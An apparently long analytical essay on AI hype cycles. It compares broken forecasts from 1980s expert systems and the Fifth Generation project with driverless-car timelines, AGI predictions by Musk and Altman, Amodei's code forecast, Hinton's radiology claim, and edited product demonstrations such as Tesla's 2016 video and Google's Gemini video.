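The American goals were also grander than the Japanese ones. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the Strategic Computing program envisioned a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". One of the program's demonstration projects was a self-driving military vehicle.

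### Expert systems and R1

Companies, meanwhile, were buying expert systems. An expert system consists of if-then rules, which programmers write after long interviews with a specialist, and a general program that applies them to the facts of a case. When a rule's conditions hold, the program adds its conclusion to the facts and looks for further rules to apply.

The best-known commercial example was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed to help the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) configure customers' orders. A simplified rule might be to add a controller if the order includes a disk drive but no controller that can run it. Adding the controller can trigger other rules, because it needs a slot in a cabinet, and the cabinet needs enough power.

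R1 delivered what advocates of expert systems had promised. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system in use. R1 was therefore exceptional, but small programs could evidently cover their costs too. The same textbook says that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

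These programs were weak because all their knowledge was in the rules. Suppose DEC had introduced a drive with an unfamiliar connector. An engineer would notice the difference and could work out what it needed from a general understanding of plugs and electricity. An expert system would apply the old rules and produce a wrong answer, or none, until somebody wrote a new rule. Each new rule might also interfere with the old ones. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs and ten thousand rules form about 50 million, so checking for conflicts gets harder much faster than the program grows, even though most pairs never interact.

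B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, described the programs in 1984 as rich in knowledge and poor at solving problems. He said people saw a few systems working and assumed that more of the same, such as a program with 30,000 rules, would be enough. People had made the same mistake about search in the 1950s. Muehlhauser also quotes a *Fortune* article from 1984, which predicted that the uses where expert systems would improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few".

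### The 1984 panel

Chandrasekaran was speaking at the panel where Schank admitted that he had not kept his own promises. Muehlhauser credits this discussion with introducing the term "AI winter", although the moderator, Drew McDermott, said that some people were already using it. The later reference article *AI winter* attributes the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but the transcript that McDermott and colleagues published does not list Minsky as a speaker.

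Drew McDermott's worst case began with the big government programmes. Strategic Computing would collapse when its autonomous vehicles didn't move, and Japan would give up on computing after the Fifth Generation failed. John McDermott, the developer of R1, doubted that disappointment would have such effects. He considered four mistaken expectations customers might have: that AI could do almost anything, that a one-day course was enough training to build a system, that every project would succeed, and that a successful system would never make mistakes. He argued that in each case, learning the truth would leave customers better informed, and they would have no reason to feel cheated as long as they got something useful.

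This is a good objection to the idea that broken promises automatically destroy trust, but it depends on customers getting something useful. An audience member who could not think of any successful expert systems since R1 asked the panel to name some. John McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and the figures from DEC and DuPont show that he was right.

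Another member of the audience replied that companies that had trained their staff from a book did have high expectations and supplied much of the money. A manager from a large corporation said his group was already trying to replace the term "AI" with "knowledge systems". The group was trying to do this during the boom, to keep expectations down, whereas in Drew McDermott's worst case people would rename their projects after a crash.

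Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the funder on the panel, was the most confident. He expected many failures but thought a few important successes would keep the money coming. A questioner reminded him that DARPA had funded speech-understanding research from 1970 to 1975, come to see it as a failure and then cut it back severely. Ohlander thought the chances of this happening again were "nil".

### The collapse

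In 1987 Jack Schwartz became head of the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing and cut its AI research "deeply and brutally", in McCorduck's words. He believed DARPA should concentrate on the most promising technologies, and that AI was not "the next wave". *AI winter* dates the end of the programme's new spending on AI to 1988.

It is hard to say how much broken promises influenced Schwartz's decision. By the late 1980s Strategic Computing was clearly going to fall short of its goal of machine intelligence, and insiders blamed poor organisation and the difficulty of combining the parts. Schwartz could have reached the same decision by comparing AI with other research, without feeling deceived. The decision may also have come too early. A military logistics program that Strategic Computing had funded went into use in 1991, and according to one published estimate, by 1995 it had repaid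 all of DARPA's spending on AI over the previous thirty years.

The market for specialised AI hardware collapsed in 1987. Its main product was the Lisp machine, an expensive computer designed to run Lisp, the language in which most American AI researchers wrote their programs. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to replace it. The collapse is poor evidence about whether expert systems worked, because a company that moved its expert system from a Lisp machine to a workstation reduced demand for the hardware while still using the software.

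In 1986, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted the promises of the early 1980s with what customers had received, and predicted another AI winter. They were right that funding would fall. They held AI researchers responsible, and thought it unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that did not perform as its makers had promised.

### Was the Fifth Generation a failure?

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". The story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, put the cost at $400 million and said that the project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japanese computer makers wanted. MITI was offering to give the software away, even to foreigners. The *Times* attributed the outcome to a change in the industry's direction, which made a sensible choice in 1982 look wrong by 1992.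 Fuchi remarked that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had not achieved "such grand goals".

The researchers MITI invited to evaluate the project that year were much kinder. Shapiro (1992) judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals, having built a complete parallel operating system in its own logic language and applications good enough to show that the approach was practical. Supporters had hoped the applications would also show that it was better than the alternatives, but they did not, and commercial use had not followed. Shapiro blamed this partly on ICOT developing applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

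Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the uncompetitive hardware the main failure. He thought the most overlooked result was a generation of well-trained computer scientists, who had learned to work across company boundaries. Gallaire was less satisfied in *Report on FGCS Project*. He had never believed that large parts of the "grand plan" could succeed, but he had expected someone to be using the technology by the end of the project. He saw little sign of this, even among the Japanese manufacturers that had supplied the engineers.

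These evaluators were hardly neutral. Shapiro had invented one of the languages that inspired ICOT's own, Tick had worked at the institute, and Gallaire had committed to logic programming at a European laboratory. Shapiro acknowledged this, comparing the evaluation workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more money.

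The original targets are a better test. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reported about 1,000 processors, as planned. Whether the project met its speed target is less clear. Furukawa's figures imply roughly 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so 1,000 processors could in theory make 200 million, well within the target range. But ICOT said that its programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor, which suggests a working speed of several million to several tens of millions of inferences a second, below the target. These are rough calculations from published summaries, and whether the target was met depends on whether the committee meant peak speed or working speed.

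The project at least roughly met its hardware plan and produced real research in parallel computing. It was a plain failure only by the standards of people, many of them foreigners, who had expected it to take over the computer industry. But the lack of users counts against it even by its own standards, since Shapiro's 1982 description of its aims included practical systems for the coming decade. It lacked users partly because ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI paid for another two years of work to move the software to ordinary computers running Unix, a widely used operating system.

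Garvey points out that American commentators called the Japanese project a failure without judging MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT in the same way. Many also claimed they had never taken the Japanese threat seriously. One participant at a Strategic Computing conference measured success by funding, saying "We've got the money."

### A boom in narrow products

People who expect today's AI to disappoint often cite the 1980s as an earlier example. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of that decade was mainly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks rather than machines with general intelligence. The historian Daniel Crevier also remembered that programs that captured a specialist's decisions seemed close, even though broad AI might still be many years off. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence,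 but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The few published forecasts of human-level AI from the period extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and the ambition to build general AI was more common than his conclusion suggests. Strategic Computing's planners wanted a machine that could think like a human. In The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum wrote that the Japanese project revived the hope of matching the whole range of the human mind, which he called "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". DEC and DuPont, however, were not paying for work toward that goal.

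The 1980s are therefore a good precedent for a forecast that investors will lose money on AI products, or that a method which works in narrow cases will disappoint when people extend it, but a much weaker one for a forecast that AI in general will stop improving. The methods that failed to scale were hand-written rules, and other methods were making progress at the same time. For instance, US banks began using neural networks to read checks just after Strategic Computing ended its new spending on AI.

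## Driverless cars: missed dates and late delivery

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Pentagon's AI programme collapsed because its autonomous vehicles failed to move. About thirty years later, carmakers and technology companies began promising the public driverless cars, usually by a specific year. These promises are easier to check than most, because the test is whether a company carries passengers without a driver by its date.

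### What the companies promised

Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, published around the end of August 2018, listed three target dates for driverless cars. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the roads in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. The table adds other well-known promises, with the main condition or limit on each and the outcome.

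| Who and when | Promise | Condition or limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years | None given | Three years late. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Regulators might take longer to approve it | Missed. Tesla began public rides with no safety monitor in the car in January 2026, in Austin |
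| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Only within mapped areas | Abandoned. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years | None given | Missed. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | None given | Tesla did not make the drive |
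| General Motors, November 2017 | A large driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Only once the cars were safe enough | Postponed in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise carried paying passengers from 2022 and stopped in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian. GM ended the funding in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Approval from regulators, which he expected in at least some places | Missed. Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |
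| Musk, 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | None given | Missed. About 20 were running unsupervised in June 2026 |

Musk renewed his forecast almost every year. In July 2020 he expected Tesla to complete the basic functions of full autonomy by December. In January 2021 he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person within the year, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if that didn't happen by the end of the year. Speech technology researchers had also kept renewing their forecasts in the 1990s. When a forecaster has predicted something "this year" for three years in a row, a fourth such prediction is very little evidence of when it will happen.

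The conditions attached to these promises are a weaker excuse than they seem. Tesla had no finished system for regulators to hold up, because the cars it sold to the public still needed a driver watching the road. GM's condition was more meaningful, since the company postponed its service when it judged that the cars needed more testing. Among the companies in the table, only Google's successor delivered roughly what it had promised, though late, and went on to offer it in many cities. Ford and GM never delivered what they had promised, although other companies showed that the goal was possible.

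### Rare situations

A car can handle almost every mile of road and still be far from safe enough to drive without a human. Suppose that once in every 1,000 miles, on average, a car meets a situation it can't handle, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without meeting one about 98 times out of 100, so its makers may reasonably think they have nearly finished. But a thousand such cars working as taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, will meet about 150 of these situations daily.

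Engineers tend to fix the common problems first. The remaining problems are rarer, so each takes more driving to find, and fixing it improves fewer miles. People who extrapolated from early test drives made much the same mistake as the 1950s researchers who extrapolated from toy problems.

In an interview that Popular Science quotes, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said developers would have to cut safety-driver interventions by more than 60 percent every year to launch in the early 2020s. The article reported actual cuts of 20 percent in some years and less than 10 percent in others. Three years of 60 percent cuts would leave 6.4 percent of the original interventions. Reaching that level would take about twelve years at 20 percent a year and more than fifty at 5 percent.

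Companies avoided part of this problem by restricting where their cars drove. A car that stays within a few mapped districts meets fewer unfamiliar junctions, and its operator can keep it away from snow. This let Waymo open in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, even though Moore was broadly right about driving in general. For the same reason, a first launch is weak evidence of when people elsewhere will get the service.

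### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Even a company with a safe driverless car would have struggled to prove it was safe by 2021. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. If a driverless car had the same death rate, the probability of no deaths in *m* hundred million miles would be e^(−1.1*m*), assuming deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. That probability is 90 percent after 10 million miles and 33 percent after 100 million, so driving that far without a death could easily be luck.

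Statisticians commonly ask for a result that would occur by luck less than 5 percent of the time. That requires e^(−1.1*m*) to be below 0.05, so *m* has to be at least 3.0 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.7. The company therefore needs about 270 million miles without a death to show that its car has a lower death rate than human drivers. If one person dies, it needs about 430 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 270 million miles without a death.

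Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads had taken ten years and the next 10 million about one more, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Those 20 million miles are less than 8 percent of the distance needed to compare a driverless car's death rate with that of human drivers. Nobody who promised a car safer than a human driver by 2018 or 2021 could have driven enough miles by then to show a lower death rate, though companies could and did launch on weaker evidence. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can show a lower injury rate after many fewer miles.

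### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving through streets and parking by itself. An opening caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had just begun selling an option called Full Self-Driving Capability, so viewers had reason to think the video showed what they could soon buy.

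Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made its 2016 self-driving video when he testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over a driver's death in a Tesla in 2018. The car followed a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's offices in Palo Alto, using a three-dimensional map that customers' cars did not have. Drivers intervened during practice runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show it parking without a driver. Elluswamy said Tesla meant to show what it could build into the system, not what customers could use in 2016.

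His defence is reasonable as a description of research, and the car presumably did drive the filmed route. But the caption mentioned neither the map nor the failed attempts, and a viewer who knew about them would have expected to wait much longer for driverless cars. The video was therefore staged as well as early. The staging can't explain much of the public distrust of 2018, though, because the testimony became widely known only in January 2023.

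### The AI winter that people expected in 2018

Eleanor Cummins wrote in the Popular Science article that missing the dates might have serious consequences for AI in general, because companies had made their predictions in public. She also cited the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018, and quoted Yann LeCun, Facebook's former AI director, who said that earlier AI winters had come "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver".

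Cummins also made a technical argument, citing the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski, who thought progress in deep learning was slowing. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, and driverless cars use it to recognise what their cameras see. In May 2018 Piekniewski had published a blog post predicting an AI winter, with driverless cars as a main piece of evidence. Cummins added that a network trained on photographs of house cats could not extend what it had learned to a lion, but acknowledged that winters are hard to predict and that recent advances might end the cycle of boom and collapse.

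No AI winter followed. In October 2018 Google released BERT, which was much better than earlier models at answering questions about a text. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable prose on most subjects, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Some driverless-car companies lost their funding in these years, but AI as a whole attracted far more money than before.

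The forecast wrongly treated driverless cars as a fair sample of AI. A driverless car is useless until its serious errors are extremely rare, whereas a language model can be useful while still making many mistakes, because someone can read its answers and discard the bad ones. Moore's figures on safety drivers were good evidence that driverless cars would arrive late, but hardly any evidence of what neural networks would do with text or proteins.

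### The service in 2026

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). By September the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. Some of the service areas are small, such as the 24 square miles of Las Vegas that Waymo was serving in October.

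Waymo also makes dated promises. In February Waymo (2026) announced that it was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of the year. As of early December, that deadline had not yet passed. The target fits the company's record. Its weekly rides had grown tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months, and at that pace would have risen from 500,000 to a million by around October. Tesla, by contrast, had no robotaxis when Musk promised that it would have a million in 2020.

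In September 2026, Waymo published a safety analysis covering 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of an expected 1,026. The estimated reduction was 95 percent for crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 93 percent for injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians.

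Waymo calculated these figures itself. US regulators require it to report its crashes, which makes the count hard to fake, but the comparison with human drivers depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark and on assumptions about crashes that people never report. A gap as large as 185 against 1,026 would remain even if the benchmark were off by a good deal. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 270 million miles.

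Tesla's service is younger and smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a safety monitor in each. A year later, about 20 cars were operating without supervision, all in Austin, according to Liu (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, a report for China's *National Business Daily*. In Texas, Tesla had 42 registered robotaxis and Waymo had 577 authorised ones. Liu also cites regulators' data on 17 known crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor on board. Two of them caused minor injuries. Without the number of miles driven, the count can't show whether Tesla's cars were better or worse than human drivers.

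The service then grew quickly. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. Tesla's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Coverage was still thin in places. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) counted 34 cars for the whole Houston service area in late October.

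On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving. A tracker that relies partly on volunteers put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. So Tesla now has a real driverless service, after years of promising one. Its mileage is far too low to judge its death rate, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90 percent chance of covering 10 million miles without a fatal crash.

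### What moved public trust

Two long-running American surveys allow a rough comparison between public trust in driverless cars and the industry's record of promises, accidents and service. The motoring organisation AAA asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The research company J.D. Power asks several questions about comfort and willingness to buy, and combines the answers into an index from 0 to 100, where higher means more confidence.

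| Date | Afraid to ride (AAA) | Confidence index (J.D. Power) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | |
| 2019 | over 70% | 36 |
| 2021 | | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | | 39 |
| 2026 | | 39 |

The share of American drivers afraid of driverless cars fell by 15 points during 2017, when companies were making some of their boldest promises. It then rose by 10 points within months, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) links the reversal to recent accidents, including the Uber death. The timing supports this, since the deadlines for 2018, 2019 and 2021 had not yet passed in spring 2018. Missing Musk's first deadline had no visible effect, as the share was still just over 70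 percent in early 2019, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

The decline between 2021 and 2023 is harder to explain. J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reports that the index fell five points, and AAA figures show that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023. Ford's target date passed in this period and Argo closed. Authorities were also investigating fatal accidents, which Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* mentions alongside the AAA figures. Yearly averages can't separate these possible causes, but an experiment could.

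The growth of the service has not restored confidence. J.D. Power's index of consumer confidence in self-driving vehicles was 36 when it was introduced (Symonds, 2019, *US consumers lack confidence in AVs, finds JD Power*) and only 39 in 2026. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent in the two years to 2026. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) even found that comfort with robotaxis had declined among drivers who had some familiarity with vehicle automation. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that in September 2025, 42 percent of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to increase road casualties and 16 percent expected a decrease. Waymo's results suggest a decrease,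 though respondents may have been thinking of Tesla or other companies.

Surveys of whether people expect driverless cars, rather than whether they fear them, do not fit well with the idea that broken promises make people expect stagnation. In early 2019, 55 percent of the people AAA surveyed still believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Gallup asked in 2018 and again in October 2025 whether driverless cars would be in common use within five years, and the share who thought so rose from 19 to 31 percent. Trust fell over the same period. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that the share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars dropped from 18 to 13 percent. Still, in early 2026, just over half of the adults surveyed by Batur and Pendyala doubted that driverless cars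 would be widely available soon.

Most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 in which 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had already taken a ride, 40 percent would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Part of this gap must come from who chooses to ride, since people who are afraid of the cars seldom book one. Living near a driverless service does not seem to be enough to make people trust it. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, most residents were still sceptical of the cars' safety and only 5 percent had recently used a driverless ride service.

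## Announced dates for general intelligence and inflated product demonstrations

Promises of AGI are much harder to check than promises of driverless cars, because the people who make them rarely say what would count as keeping them. Forecasts about particular jobs, such as programming or reading medical scans, are easier to check, and at least one was closer to the truth than its critics acknowledge.

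### Altman and Musk on general intelligence

In early January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that the post gave no timeline. Altman did give a year for a smaller claim, that the first AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Hints from OpenAI employees then set off rumours that the company had already reached AGI. Two weeks after the post, Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported.

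Altman set no deadline for the claim about know-how, so nobody can say he missed it. The claim about agents was roughly right for software companies, some of which had handed most of their programming to AI by the start of 2026. It was much less accurate for the rest of the economy, though he had hedged it with the word "might". Altman may also have been less confident than he sounded. In the same post, he announced that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a September 2026 interview, he said that a year earlier he had not thought a short path to superintelligence was likely. Few readers of the January post would have guessed this, although a company can pursue something it expects to be far off.

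Elon Musk has given actual years, and several of them.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI, most likely | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Late 2025 | AGI at his company xAI, within a couple of years | Possibly 2026 | Open |
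| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open |

The first forecast comes from Fortune (2022), the second from Fortune (2024), the next two from Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), and the last from Mehta (2026), *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. At the end of 2025 Musk was still telling his staff to expect AGI, so he can't easily argue that it arrived unnoticed that year. In early 2026 he declared that "we have entered the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). The singularity usually means the point at which machines improve too fast for people to predict what follows, and it is even harder to test for than AGI.

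The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. The dates support him. In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, the deadline moved 24 months, so the promised wait shrank only from about 21 months to 16. But the newer forecast leaves out physical work and sets a higher bar for digital work, because a system could be smarter than any one person and still fall short of superhuman at some tasks. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast, and Musk did not respond to either offer. Musk's most cautious forecast, for 2029, is also the oldest.

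### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. Time gives the company's historical definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat gives another, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Gizmodo cites IBM's definition, under which AI must "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task".

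The strongest systems of late 2026 can complete day-long programming tasks and produce mathematical proofs, but they almost certainly fall short of OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nursing, building and plumbing all need a body, so a system without one would have to beat people at nearly everything else, with little supervision, to reach "most".

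There is a good case that the same systems meet OpenAI's other definition. They know more subjects than any person does, and they are better than nearly everyone at mathematics and programming. A sceptic could reply, as Marcus did in September, that AI still makes things up and has not written a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the phrase "generally smarter" does not specify how many such failures are allowed.

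IBM's definition is the strictest, because a system fails it if people do even one mental task better. Suppose there were 100 equally valuable kinds of work, all mental, and an autonomous system beat people at 60. The system would be AGI by OpenAI's first definition, but it would not meet IBM's until it at least matched people at the other 40.

Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" doesn't specify any of these. A supporter can therefore say that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and has more or less done so, while a critic can say that it promised AGI and has not delivered, even if they agree on every test result. Musk's 2024 definition, "smarter than the smartest human" (quoted in Quartz), is clearer, but it leaves open which abilities to compare.

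### Amodei's forecast about code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing practically all of it after a year (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what the program was for, how its parts fitted together and whether the design was secure. People who quote the forecast as a promise to replace programmers leave out this qualification.

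He did not say whose code he meant, and the answer depends heavily on that. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* took the most charitable reading, Anthropic's own code, and checked it a little over seven months later. It estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged, meaning added to the company's shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company-wide share would be closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts, but few people count a programmer's output that way.

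Redwood Research concluded that the forecast had probably failed, and guessed that AI would take nine to fifteen months to reach 90 percent instead. That guess looks about right. In January 2026, between ten and eleven months after the forecast, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny works on Anthropic's coding tool, so he had reason to praise it, and he didn't explain how he had counted. If he was even roughly correct, then at Anthropic the first half of Amodei's forecast came true some months late and the second half came true on time. The forecast failed elsewhere, since a separate Fortune (2026) article put AI's share at about 20 to 40 percent in most other businesses that month, up from almost nothing three years earlier.

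Redwood Research was more troubled by how Amodei described the result. In the autumn of 2025 he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when pressed that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Journalists reported his first answer. A forecaster who expects something within three to six months presumably thinks its chance is well under 100 percent, so missing once by a few months is forgivable. Claiming that a failed prediction came true is worse, because outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's code and have to take the company's word for it.

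A high share of AI-written code is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. AI makes code so easy to produce that engineers request a lot of code they wouldn't otherwise have written, which raises AI's share without saving much time. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would still be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

Amodei made a bigger forecast at the same event, which is still unresolved. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer within two to four years, which meant March 2027 at the earliest. He acknowledged that the technology might stop improving within months, and said people would then laugh at him for ten years. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A year or two is a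 reasonable margin for a forecast about a decade, but it is several times longer than the whole period covered by his code forecast.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. Most people who quote him stop there, but in Data Skeptic's fuller version he added that "it might be ten years". The online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts the longer deadline in November 2026.

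The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training. The advice was bad, because the shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. The average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

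None of these figures shows whether software reads scans better than people do. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans discusses, and the rest on supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Regulators require new approval for a retrained model, and insurers are reluctant to cover a machine that could repeat the same mistake on many patients. Radiologists could therefore stay in demand even if Hinton had been right about the technology.

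Hinton was also wrong about the technology, at least on the five-year date. In 2025, Mousa found that most radiology models looked for a single condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. They did well where developers had plenty of clean data, but a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. That left a year to get from single findings to the whole job, and nothing in Mousa's account suggests it was close. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he conceded some of this in May 2025, saying that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong on timing but not on direction. The first two points are fair, but the claim about direction is hard to disprove because any improvement would support it.

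### How a demonstration misleads

A company can mislead viewers with a film of a working product even when all the footage is real. Such a film looks like better evidence than a forecast because viewers can watch the product work.

A system that completes only 15 percent of the tasks people give it can still look capable in a demonstration video. Its makers can choose a task that suits it and record several attempts. Even if the task were no easier than average, ten independent attempts would give them an 80 percent chance of at least one success, and twenty would give them 96 percent. If the system still struggles, they can add a hint, a worked example or special equipment, like the detailed map behind Tesla's 2016 video. An editor then cuts the failures, the hints and the waiting. Although everything left in the video really happened, viewers will believe that the system does this sort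 of task quickly, reliably and without help, and all three beliefs may be false.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws, plays games and does tricks while a voice comments immediately on the action. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google's staff had given Gemini still pictures and typed instructions, not video and speech.

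| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out what the duck is made of after hearing it squeak | Showed a photo and typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Three cups | Gemini follows a ball hidden under moving cups | Typed where the ball began and showed stills of each swap |
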